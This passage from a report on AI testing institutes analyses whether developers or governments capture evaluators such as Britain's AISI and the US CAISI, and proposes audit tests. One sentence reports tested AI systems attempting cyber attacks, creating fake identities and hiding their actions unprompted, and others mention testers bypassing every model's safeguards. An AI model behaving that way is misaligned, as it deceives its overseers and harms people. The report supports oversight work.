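- whether she holds any financial interest in OpenAI, and if so when she declared it;
- which evaluations of OpenAI's models she supervised or withdrew from;
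- whether the vice-chair can see unpublished findings, choose tests or comment on drafts;
- who pays for the Hoover fellowship.

Her two former government jobs may have created a greater conflict of interest than her past at OpenAI. The minister for AI thanked her both for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages AI investment. An alarming test result could have made it harder to establish the zones. This kind of conflict can arise without any action by a developer, and AISI's director could face it too if the government started judging the institute by how much investment Britain attracts.

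### Evidence that developers do not control the findings

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published many unfavourable findings about AI companies' models. The Indian Express reports that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. According to Computer Weekly, the testers could get past every system's safeguards, though this took longer over time. In August 2026 Eastern Eye reported on tests in which AI systems attempted cyber attacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, without being told to.

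AISI can also publish quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it, and released its findings six days later. Around the same time, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much faster at completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

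Some of these findings are better evidence of independence than others. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking, so a government report that agreed is weaker evidence, and it may even have made the model look impressive. It is much harder to see how a company would gain from a report that testers had defeated its safeguards in six hours.

Bad news about every model also harms no company in particular. A developer would probably mind more if AISI reported that its safeguards failed three times as often as a competitor's. Journalists sometimes leave out the model's name as well, at AISI's request or with its agreement. For safety reasons, for example, The New York Times did not name the chatbot that produced the anthrax recipe. This is sensible, but it prevents readers from checking whether AISI treats companies equally. An auditor with confidential access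 to the full results could check this.

The record as a whole makes it unlikely that developers decide what AISI concludes. It is weaker evidence about what AISI leaves out, because outsiders can't count the findings it never published.

### When a developer withholds a model

In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Events in September showed that this access was fragile.

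| Model | AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, launched 1 September | None before release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September | Tested before release |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, launched 22 September | The White House reportedly asked both companies to wait for US testing |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | AISI was testing it by 12 October |

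Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI could not test before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne's committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access as soon as possible.

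Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official saying this was the policy for "every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. If the policy did cover every model, AISI may have had its earlier access to Astra because US testers had already finished with it.

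An auditor should check whether a developer withheld models to punish AISI for unfavourable reports by putting the dates of the reports and refusals on one timeline. The timing here is somewhat suspicious, because AISI's findings about uninstructed attacks came out only weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, not just AISI, and OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra even though AISI had broken into its chatbot. American policy explains these facts better than retaliation does.

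The restriction did not last long. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He had spent weeks negotiating with the US government and the companies to keep AISI's access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeated a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position after his lobbying.

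The episode still gives AISI a reason to be careful. Its staff now know that they can lose access to a model overnight, and that ministers will have to ask a foreign government and several companies to restore it. They might avoid an awkward test or soften a sentence without anyone asking them to. In July, before this happened, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain could lose access to technology at its partners' whim. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British protections in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law summarises the committee's view that AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

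Companies also decide what happens after an evaluation. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the same committee that they would act if AISI or the intelligence services showed them that a model was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Liam Booth-Smith, the former Downing Street chief of staff who now works for Anthropic, said that the company would withdraw such a model if the evidence was convincing, which Anthropic would presumably judge for itself. Both representatives added that a developer can't always switch off a model that another company hosts.

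### The directors' letter

At the end of November 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although they remained "highly uncertain".

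One of the passages reported in the press matters for AISI's access to models, though none is about its access or independence. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors warned that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun. Developers already use their models internally to build the next ones. If the first signs appear during that work, an institute that sees a model shortly before its release will see them late, or only if the company shares them.

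The letter is also weak evidence of independence from developers, since some of them were giving similar warnings. On the day the government published it, Anthropic's chief executive said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. The letter suited the Prime Minister, who had asked AISI to publish it and cited it in Parliament when he set out his plans for an international agreement. He may simply have acted on good advice. An auditor could check whether he influenced the letter by comparing it with AISI's earlier internal assessments to see when the directors reached its conclusions.

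### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The pollution experiment in Gujarat, described earlier, is the best available evidence on how inspectors behave when they depend on the companies they inspect. To check the auditors that factories had chosen and paid, Duflo and colleagues sent independent technicians, mostly from engineering colleges, to measure the same pollutants at the same factories.

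Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, while the technicians found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern that did not appear in the technicians' results. A reading slightly under the limit let a factory pass and presumably looked more believable than a very clean one.

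Under the reform, a factory could no longer choose a lenient auditor or withhold the fee, which the researchers set high enough to cover an honest audit. The technicians rechecked about a fifth of the readings, so a false reading might be detected.

The cluster below the limit shrank. Pollution fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face a serious penalty once the regulator had accurate readings, made the largest cuts.

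Developers do not pay AISI, but controlling access can give them the same influence as paying a fee. A developer that can choose among AISI, the US centre and METR can favour the tester it finds easiest to deal with, much as a factory could. Anthropic's chief executive has recommended METR as an independent evaluator, and the Bloomberg columnist in Mint objected that developers should not alone decide who examines them.

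Random assignment is difficult when a country has only one institute, though its director could randomly choose which team tests which model. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar bodies, so these institutes could in principle recheck one another's work. But a second institute would need the developer's permission, whereas the Gujarat technicians only had to visit a factory and take a sample.

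### Four tests for biased evaluations

#### Results just below a threshold

Suppose an institute rates a model "high risk" if attacks on it succeed at least 20 per cent of the time. Over several years, 16 models have scores within five points of that threshold. Thirteen are just below it and three are at or just above it. If a score in this range were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of finding 13 or more below would be:

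P = (560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.011

If each score were equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about once in 94 attempts. But if most models are fairly safe, lower scores will be more common anyway. With a 60 per cent chance that each score falls below the threshold, the probability rises to about once in 15 attempts (0.065), and the result is no longer very surprising.

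Developers could also cause a cluster honestly, if they know the threshold and improve their safeguards only until the model passes. The scores would be accurate, and the institute would have done nothing wrong. Only a second measurement can distinguish this from false reporting, as the technicians' readings did in Gujarat.

Some bodies publish no numerical threshold. The auditor can then look for models the body publicly described as "moderate" even though their numbers resemble those of "serious" cases.

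#### Differences from independent re-runs

An independent team repeats the institute's tests with the same model versions, tools and amount of time. Honest mistakes should make some published results too high and others too low. If the institute favours Northway, the invented developer, the re-runs should find more problems in Northway's models than in other companies'.

| Models | Successful attacks in published reports | Successful attacks in re-runs | Difference |
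|---|---|---|---|
| Northway's | 12% | 21% | 9 points |
| Other developers' | 15% | 17% | 2 points |

In the re-runs, the second team found more problems in every company's models, perhaps because it was slightly better at attacking them. Subtracting the 2-point difference leaves 7 points specific to Northway. If each percentage comes from 500 independent attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for those 7 points runs from about 1 to 13. This would justify reading the test logs, but not yet a public accusation.

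The second team must test the same version of the model as the first team. If Northway has fixed the model since then, the re-run may find fewer problems and make an overly favorable report look accurate. The institute should ask the developer to preserve the tested version for at least a year. If the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be downloaded, the institute can keep its own copy.

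#### Tests dropped after an objection

Checking for altered results won't reveal that an institute skipped a test that would have embarrassed a developer. To make skipped tests detectable, the institute needs to list its planned tests, with dates, before the developer hears about them, and record every cancellation.

In a hypothetical institute, developers objected to 12 of 60 planned tests. The staff dropped 6 of those 12 and 4 of the other 48. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The main alternative to capture is that the developers were right. They know their models well and might have noticed that a test measured a fault in the software around the model.

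The auditor can check whether the institute kept using the same test on other companies. If Northway objected that a test was invalid and the staff stopped using it on everyone, the objection was probably sound, or at least the institute treated it as sound. If the staff dropped the test for Northway but ran it on three competitors the next month, they need a better reason than the test being invalid. The auditor should check objections about security the same way.

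Developers can also stop a test without objecting to it, for example by granting access too late. The record should therefore include tests that staff abandoned for lack of time, along with the reason time ran short.

#### Time from finding to publication

For each serious finding, the auditor records when testers first confirmed it, when the developer learned of it, when the developer fixed it and when the public could read about it. A long wait before publication can be reasonable. For example, if a weakness lets people obtain instructions for a biological weapon, nobody should publish the method before the developer has fixed the weakness.

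The date a company fixes a weakness helps show how much of a delay in publication is due to security. Suppose testers confirm a weakness on 1 March and Northway fixes it on 31 March, but the report appears on 20 June, a week after Northway has raised money from investors. The need to keep the weakness secret until it was fixed explains the first 30 days. The institute has to explain the other 81, and its emails may show an ordinary cause, such as an editor's illness, or a request from Northway.

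The median delay before publication has to include unpublished findings. For example, an institute might have ten unfavourable findings, six published after 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 90 days and four still unpublished after more than 90 days. The median is 40 days for the six published findings but 80 days for all ten, since the fifth and sixth shortest waits are 70 and 90 days. An institute that measured only its published reports could make its record look better by never publishing the worst findings.

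This measure would be more useful for findings that the developer had not announced. AISI's six days for Mythos would look excellent, but Anthropic had already announced the danger.

### Contractors at the European AI Office

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, buys some of its technical help from outside contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of AI safety work, divided mainly into lots for separate risks, such as cyber attacks and loss of human control. A contractor may also have AI developers as clients or business partners, which would put it closer than AISI to the Gujarat auditors' old position.

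Under an earlier contract, the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera helped the AI Office with its code of practice for general-purpose models. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that both firms had commercial interests in the AI market. The groups also complained that developers had better access to the people drafting the code than civil society organisations did.

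The Commission has consistently said that independent experts prepared the code with contributions from about a thousand participants. This fairly answers any suggestion that the consultancies wrote it. It is less convincing about support work, because a contractor that organises meetings or summarises comments can affect what the experts read. A consultancy's ties to the industry show a conflict of interest, but they do not show that the code was changed as a result. An auditor could settle much of this by comparing the original comments with the summaries the experts received.

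Conflicts of interest in evaluation contracts may matter more, because a contractor's findings could lead to action against a developer. The AI Act requires the experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. But a consultancy that doesn't build models could still earn most of its income from installing one company's products. If it receives €1 million from the Commission and €20 million from work that depends on a developer's goodwill, a harsh report could cost it far more than the contract is worth. The auditor should ask each contractor how much it earns from developers and their resellers, and have another contractor repeat a random sample of its tests.

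## Weighing the evidence: the US testing centre as an example

Most audits turn up several suspicious facts, but nobody admits wrongdoing. The auditor then has to decide how much the facts prove together, and whether something other than capture explains them better. The US centre is a good case to practise on because it has well-known troubles whose causes are unclear.

### Turning signs into odds

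Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives a way to combine evidence:

odds of capture afterwards = odds before × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2 × …

Each ratio is the chance of finding the sign in a captured body divided by the chance of finding it in an uncaptured one. Suppose an auditor examines a testing institute with weak oversight. The institute and all the percentages are invented. Before opening the institute's files, she puts the odds of capture at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. She then finds three signs.

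| Sign | Captured institutes with this sign | Other institutes with this sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hires from developers | 96% | 80% | 1.2 |
| An official has undisclosed shares in a developer | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Managers overrode testers and gave no reason | 50% | 10% | 5 |

The odds are 1/4 × 1.2 × 3 × 5 = 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82 per cent.

Hiring from developers is weak evidence of capture, because an honest institute that wants competent testers does it too. By itself, it would raise the probability of capture from 20 to 23 per cent. If a journalist found ten former Northway employees at the institute, each extra name would add little to the case, because an honest institute would have hired most of them too.

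Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent once we know whether the institute is captured. They may not be, because an institute with careless record-keeping could easily lose a declaration of shares and also fail to write down why managers overrode a tester. Suppose both signs appear together in 18 per cent of captured institutes and 3 per cent of others. The pair then has a ratio of 6 instead of 15, and the odds of capture become 1/4 × 1.2 × 6 = 1.8, a probability of about 64 per cent.

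The starting odds matter just as much. With the same evidence but starting odds of 1 to 20, the result is about 26 per cent. The auditor should therefore write down her starting odds, and her reasons for them, before she sees the evidence.

A sign is also weaker when it comes from an unnamed source. Suppose the auditor knows about the overrides only from a newspaper story that quotes an anonymous employee. If such a story appears 90 per cent of the time when overrides happened and 10 per cent of the time when they didn't, it would appear for 50 per cent of captured institutes and 18 per cent of the others. The ratio between these rates is about 2.8, down from 5 without the uncertainty about the source.

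Evidence in the institute's favour has a ratio below 1. If the institute published a harsh report on Northway, and captured institutes do this only 0.4 times as often as uncaptured ones, the estimate falls from 64 per cent to about 42 per cent. An auditor who lists only suspicious facts will nearly always reach a high estimate.

Nobody has counted captured testing institutes, so the ratios are judgements and two careful people could disagree about them. The method still helps identify which sign the conclusion depends on. At 64 or even 82 per cent, the auditor has good grounds to demand the emails behind the overrides, but she shouldn't publish a finding of capture.

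The calculation also groups every explanation other than capture into a single alternative. Unexplained overrides may be five times as common in captured institutes as in others generally, but no more common than in understaffed ones. When assessing a real body, it helps to name the rival explanations and test each one.

### A new mission in 2025

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. It cannot require companies to hand over models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. It made the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

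In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* named it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. The centre was to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. It would also help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

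Serena Oduro of the research group Data & Society thought the new mission left out universities and civil society. But in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), she also recalled that getting the old institute to take bias and discrimination seriously had been "an uphill battle". The change therefore continued a trend that began under Biden.

### Two directors in three months

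In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, but he left within days. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Anthropic in December 2024.

The department's version is milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an unnamed official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction while he was still going through the hiring process. The Daily Signal, which published the article, first reported that Burns would leave the centre and later corrected this. The accounts differ only on why he lost the job.

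Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that decision unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Chris Fall took the post instead. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That month, the Commerce Department removed the description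 of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment had always been temporary. The department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head and expected to name a permanent one within weeks, but had still not done so in November.

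### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order assigns the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design classified tests of cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department, and with it the centre, has only a consultative role.

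A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, which relied on unnamed sources. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office is part of the White House. The centre would continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. In response, a White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the report.

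Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, Anthropic then announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Because the centre couldn't publish a report, the public had only Anthropic's account of what the researchers had found.

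The centre did not stop publishing entirely. In July it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. The assessment is on NIST's website, so its existence is better established than that of the order to stop publishing.

Members of both parties asked for explanations. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to let the centre publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed to its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

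On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick asking the department to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of documents about the testing agreements and the block on publishing reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to study this and publish results "as appropriate" under Trump's AI Action Plan. The letter cites press reports that the White House had ousted both directors. In Fall's case, the department has confirmed only that he resigned.

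### Money and the bill to make the centre permanent

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund brought its budget to about $15 million. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His reason was that people with the right skills can easily earn more in industry.

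No statute sets out the centre's duties, so a future administration could change them again or close the centre. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill that would put the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June.

Obernolte thought $20 million was too little. He proposed $100 million but then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many top technical experts the centre could hire. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that the figure was also low because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee in charge of spending.

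The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to another department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and that goal could conflict with issuing a warning about an American product.

### Toward the White House

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. CNA carried a Reuters summary of the article, which names none of these officials. If the Commerce official is right, the White House was involved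 in running the centre from about April, the month Burns lost his post.

By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, two former officials who also asked for anonymity said the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts support each other fairly well, since one comes from people who had left the government and the other from a White House official who defended the move. Neither account shows whether the change is formal, or whether anyone in the White House can alter or stop a finding.

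Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Obernolte hopes to pass AI legislation before they take over on 3 January 2027, and his bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). A rival bill, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make the NSA the main tester. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the agency before release, and the Commerce Department would write the rules (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

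### Four explanations

Developers may have influenced the government to weaken the centre or use it for their own ends. The White House may have wanted political control over what the centre says and who runs it. Officials may have stopped its reports to protect national security. Or the centre may have had too little money and too few people.

The ratings in the table are judgements. "Good" means the explanation would lead us to expect the event, "fair" means it could easily fit the event, and "poor" means it makes the event surprising.

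| Event | Basis | Developer influence | Political control | Secrecy | Lack of money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mission, June 2025 | On record | Good | Good | Poor | No bearing |
| Burns removed, April 2026 | Replacement on record; reason from press reports | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Web pages on agreements removed, May | Press report; no reason given | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
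| OpenAI asks for a stronger centre, June | On record | Poor, with an exception | No bearing | No bearing | Fair |
| Order to stop publishing, June | Unnamed sources | Fair | Good | Good | Poor |
| Fall resigns, July | On record; reason disputed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Report on Kimi K3, July | On record | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Budget stays at $10 million | On record | Fair | Fair | No bearing | Good |
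| Senior officials move toward the White House, October and November | Unnamed sources | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |

#### Developer influence

The 2025 mission is the best evidence for this explanation, because it reads like what the industry would have wanted. The executive order also shows signs of influence. David Sacks, the venture capitalist whose ethics waivers were discussed earlier, had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, he still helped persuade Trump to delay the order, and dropped his opposition after the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. The Brennan Center adds that some developers gave large sums to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from rules.

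The removal of Burns is evidence against capture. A developer that had captured the centre would want its former researcher in charge, yet the administration reportedly removed him because of that link. The centre does still have people from the industry, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. As in the invented institute, we can infer very little from his old job.

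The accounts of Burns's removal mention no competitor of Anthropic, and the Pentagon dispute is enough to explain it, though hostility to Anthropic could in principle be a favour to a rival developer. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) does report that another company, Amazon, took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June.

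OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Its policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the week of the executive order, proposed making the centre the government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced models. The company wanted the centre's civilian scientists, rather than the NSA, to oversee these models, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). This fits poorly with the claim that developers set out to deprive the centre of resources.

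OpenAI's request for a stronger centre fits better with an older version of capture theory, in which established firms want a regulator they find acceptable. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* links a stronger centre to a single national system for AI safety, which would spare the company from having to follow many different state laws. A company can also want this for honest reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the proposal would write into federal law safety rules that California, New York and Illinois had passed or were considering, so OpenAI was not simply asking to escape them. The request is evidence against one kind of developer influence, but neither for nor against the kind that the older theory describes.

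The centre's publications also don't suggest that developers wanted to silence it. Both evaluations Budd cites are of DeepSeek's models. American developers gain when a government laboratory finds faults in a cheaper Chinese rival, so an order that stopped all such reports would have deprived them of useful publicity.

#### Political control

This explanation fits the most events. It accounts for the choice of directors, the White House's role in the order to stop publishing and the later change in reporting lines. It also fits how the administration handled Anthropic's models in June. The centre seems to have tested them a few days before the export restrictions, but its results had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

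The weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost anything the administration does. Publishing or withholding reports, and hiring or dismissing staff, would all look like control. Rivalry within the government would also produce many of the same events. Axios describes a clash between Bessent and Cairncross over who should lead the response to AI, and the Journal's sources said that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The centre may have lost a dispute over responsibilities that had little to do with the content of its reports.

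#### National security secrecy

The timing of the publication halt supports this explanation. Officials worried that new models could help people carry out cyber attacks or make biological weapons, and they had just set up classified testing. It would be sensible to check whether the centre's public reports could reveal anything the classified tests were meant to protect.

But the centre's job was unclassified evaluation, and the NSA can keep its own results secret without stopping others from publishing theirs. Secrecy is also a poor reason to leave out findings about Chinese propaganda, which are no help in attacking a computer network. The report on Kimi K3 is less of a problem, even though it covers cyber attacks, because the model was already public and anyone could test it. If secrecy were the whole explanation, we would expect the centre to keep publishing on models like that one and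 on subjects unrelated to weapons.

#### Lack of money and staff

In July, Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their latest models listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by the US centre. AISI has several times as much money and more than three times as many staff as the US centre. A small centre might struggle to test the models, let alone write up the results for the public.

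A shortage does not explain why officials would order a pause, though, because an overworked centre would publish less without any instruction. It also doesn't explain why the department gave up a director it had already recruited. And the shortage may be as much a result of the centre's problems as a cause, since good researchers have little reason to join a body that keeps losing its directors and can't publish their work.

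### Is it bad to be close to the White House?

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicise judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that often criticises the administration, thinks treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

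Other people see an opportunity. The centre was independent of the White House on paper, so nobody had to listen to it. If its officials work beside the people who decide whether to restrict a model, their tests may finally influence those decisions, and the centre may find it easier to get money. In Britain, Jade Leung similarly advised the Prime Minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer.

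Both sides could be right, because influence and independence are different things. A scientist can brief the president regularly and still publish her findings if the rules let her decide the wording. The British comparison partly supports the optimists, since AISI kept publishing unfavourable results while Leung held both jobs. But the US centre is moving closer to the White House after reportedly losing the freedom to publish, which makes the critics' fears more plausible. The optimists' case would be much stronger if the centre resumed regular reports, including unflattering ones about American models.

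### A provisional verdict

Political control is the best single explanation. Secrecy is a serious alternative explanation for the publication halt, and lack of money is a likely reason for the centre's general weakness. These causes can combine. The public evidence does not establish capture by developers.

Without anonymous sources, the auditor would lose the evidence of the order to stop publishing and the move toward the White House, along with most of what the press has reported about why Burns left. The new mission, the change of directors, the flat budget, the Kimi K3 report and OpenAI's proposal would remain. That evidence would still slightly favour political control over developer influence, but the auditor could conclude only that a small agency had been through a bad year.

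The four tests lead to a similar result. The 2025 statement and the AI Action Plan set out what the centre should do, so the purpose is clear enough. Dropping the findings on Chinese propaganda looks like a departure, although the words "as appropriate" leave officials some room. If the Journal's sources are right, the reported instruction from Cairncross and others is an action that explains at least part of the loss of public reports. The case fails on the beneficiary, because no record shows which company gained from that loss or that any company asked for it.

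If White House staff held back reports because the findings would embarrass them, that would point to capture by the officials themselves. But the events would look the same from outside if staff sincerely thought that publishing was dangerous, in which case holding the reports back would be a policy choice, perhaps a bad one.

Lutnick made the 2025 change of mission openly, and an open change does not normally count as capture. An auditor would still want to know who drafted it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. That inquiry has established nothing so far and concerns a different part of the department's work, so it should not affect the verdict on the centre.

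### Documents that would settle it

A few records would do more to separate the explanations than another year of press reports:

- **The instruction to stop publishing**, with its date, author and reasons. A reference to specific classified material would support secrecy, and a demand to clear the message with the White House would support political control. If a developer's complaint arrived shortly before it, the auditor would have to take developer influence much more seriously.
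- **A list of every evaluation since January 2026**, with drafts and the decision on each. If officials released reports on Chinese models and withheld equally harmless ones on American models, secrecy would be a poor explanation. The auditor would then need to find out whether officials were protecting the companies or the administration's policy.
- **The testing agreements from 2024 and 2026.** If the new versions let a company veto publication and the old ones did not, the companies gained something definite. Emails about the deleted web pages should show who wanted them gone.
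- **Burns's personnel file**, and any messages about him between the White House, the department and other developers.
- **The memo that sets out the new reporting lines.** The key clause would be the one on who approves the final wording of a finding.
- **Staffing and budget records.** Cancelled tests, unfilled posts and rejected job offers from before June would support the shortage explanation.

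Some of these papers may be classified, and journalists will have trouble getting the rest. Commerce's inspector general could ask for the department's records, and the new committee chairs in Congress will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Khanna's August questions cover the first, third and fourth items and would be a good place to start.

Some answers may come without any documents. If the centre gets $100 million and hires a full staff but still publishes nothing, lack of money was not the main problem. If classified testing is under way and the unclassified reports still do not resume, a temporary security pause becomes a less likely explanation.

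## Choosing safeguards and counting their costs

If a law had required it, someone outside the US centre would already hold some of the records that would settle its case, such as its testing agreements. Such a rule takes little money or time. Other safeguards are expensive or slow, or put off good applicants, so a public body should start with the control points that its own map shows to be weakly protected. For example, better reviewers won't help a computing programme whose director alone allocates a fifth of the chip-hours.

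### Shares and recusals

An official who sells her shares in developers has one less motive to favour them, even in informal decisions that no recusal would cover. This matters most for directors, who influence too many decisions to recuse themselves from each one. The case for requiring officials to sell rests more on reasoning than on data, because it is hard to compare officials who had to sell with similar officials who didn't.

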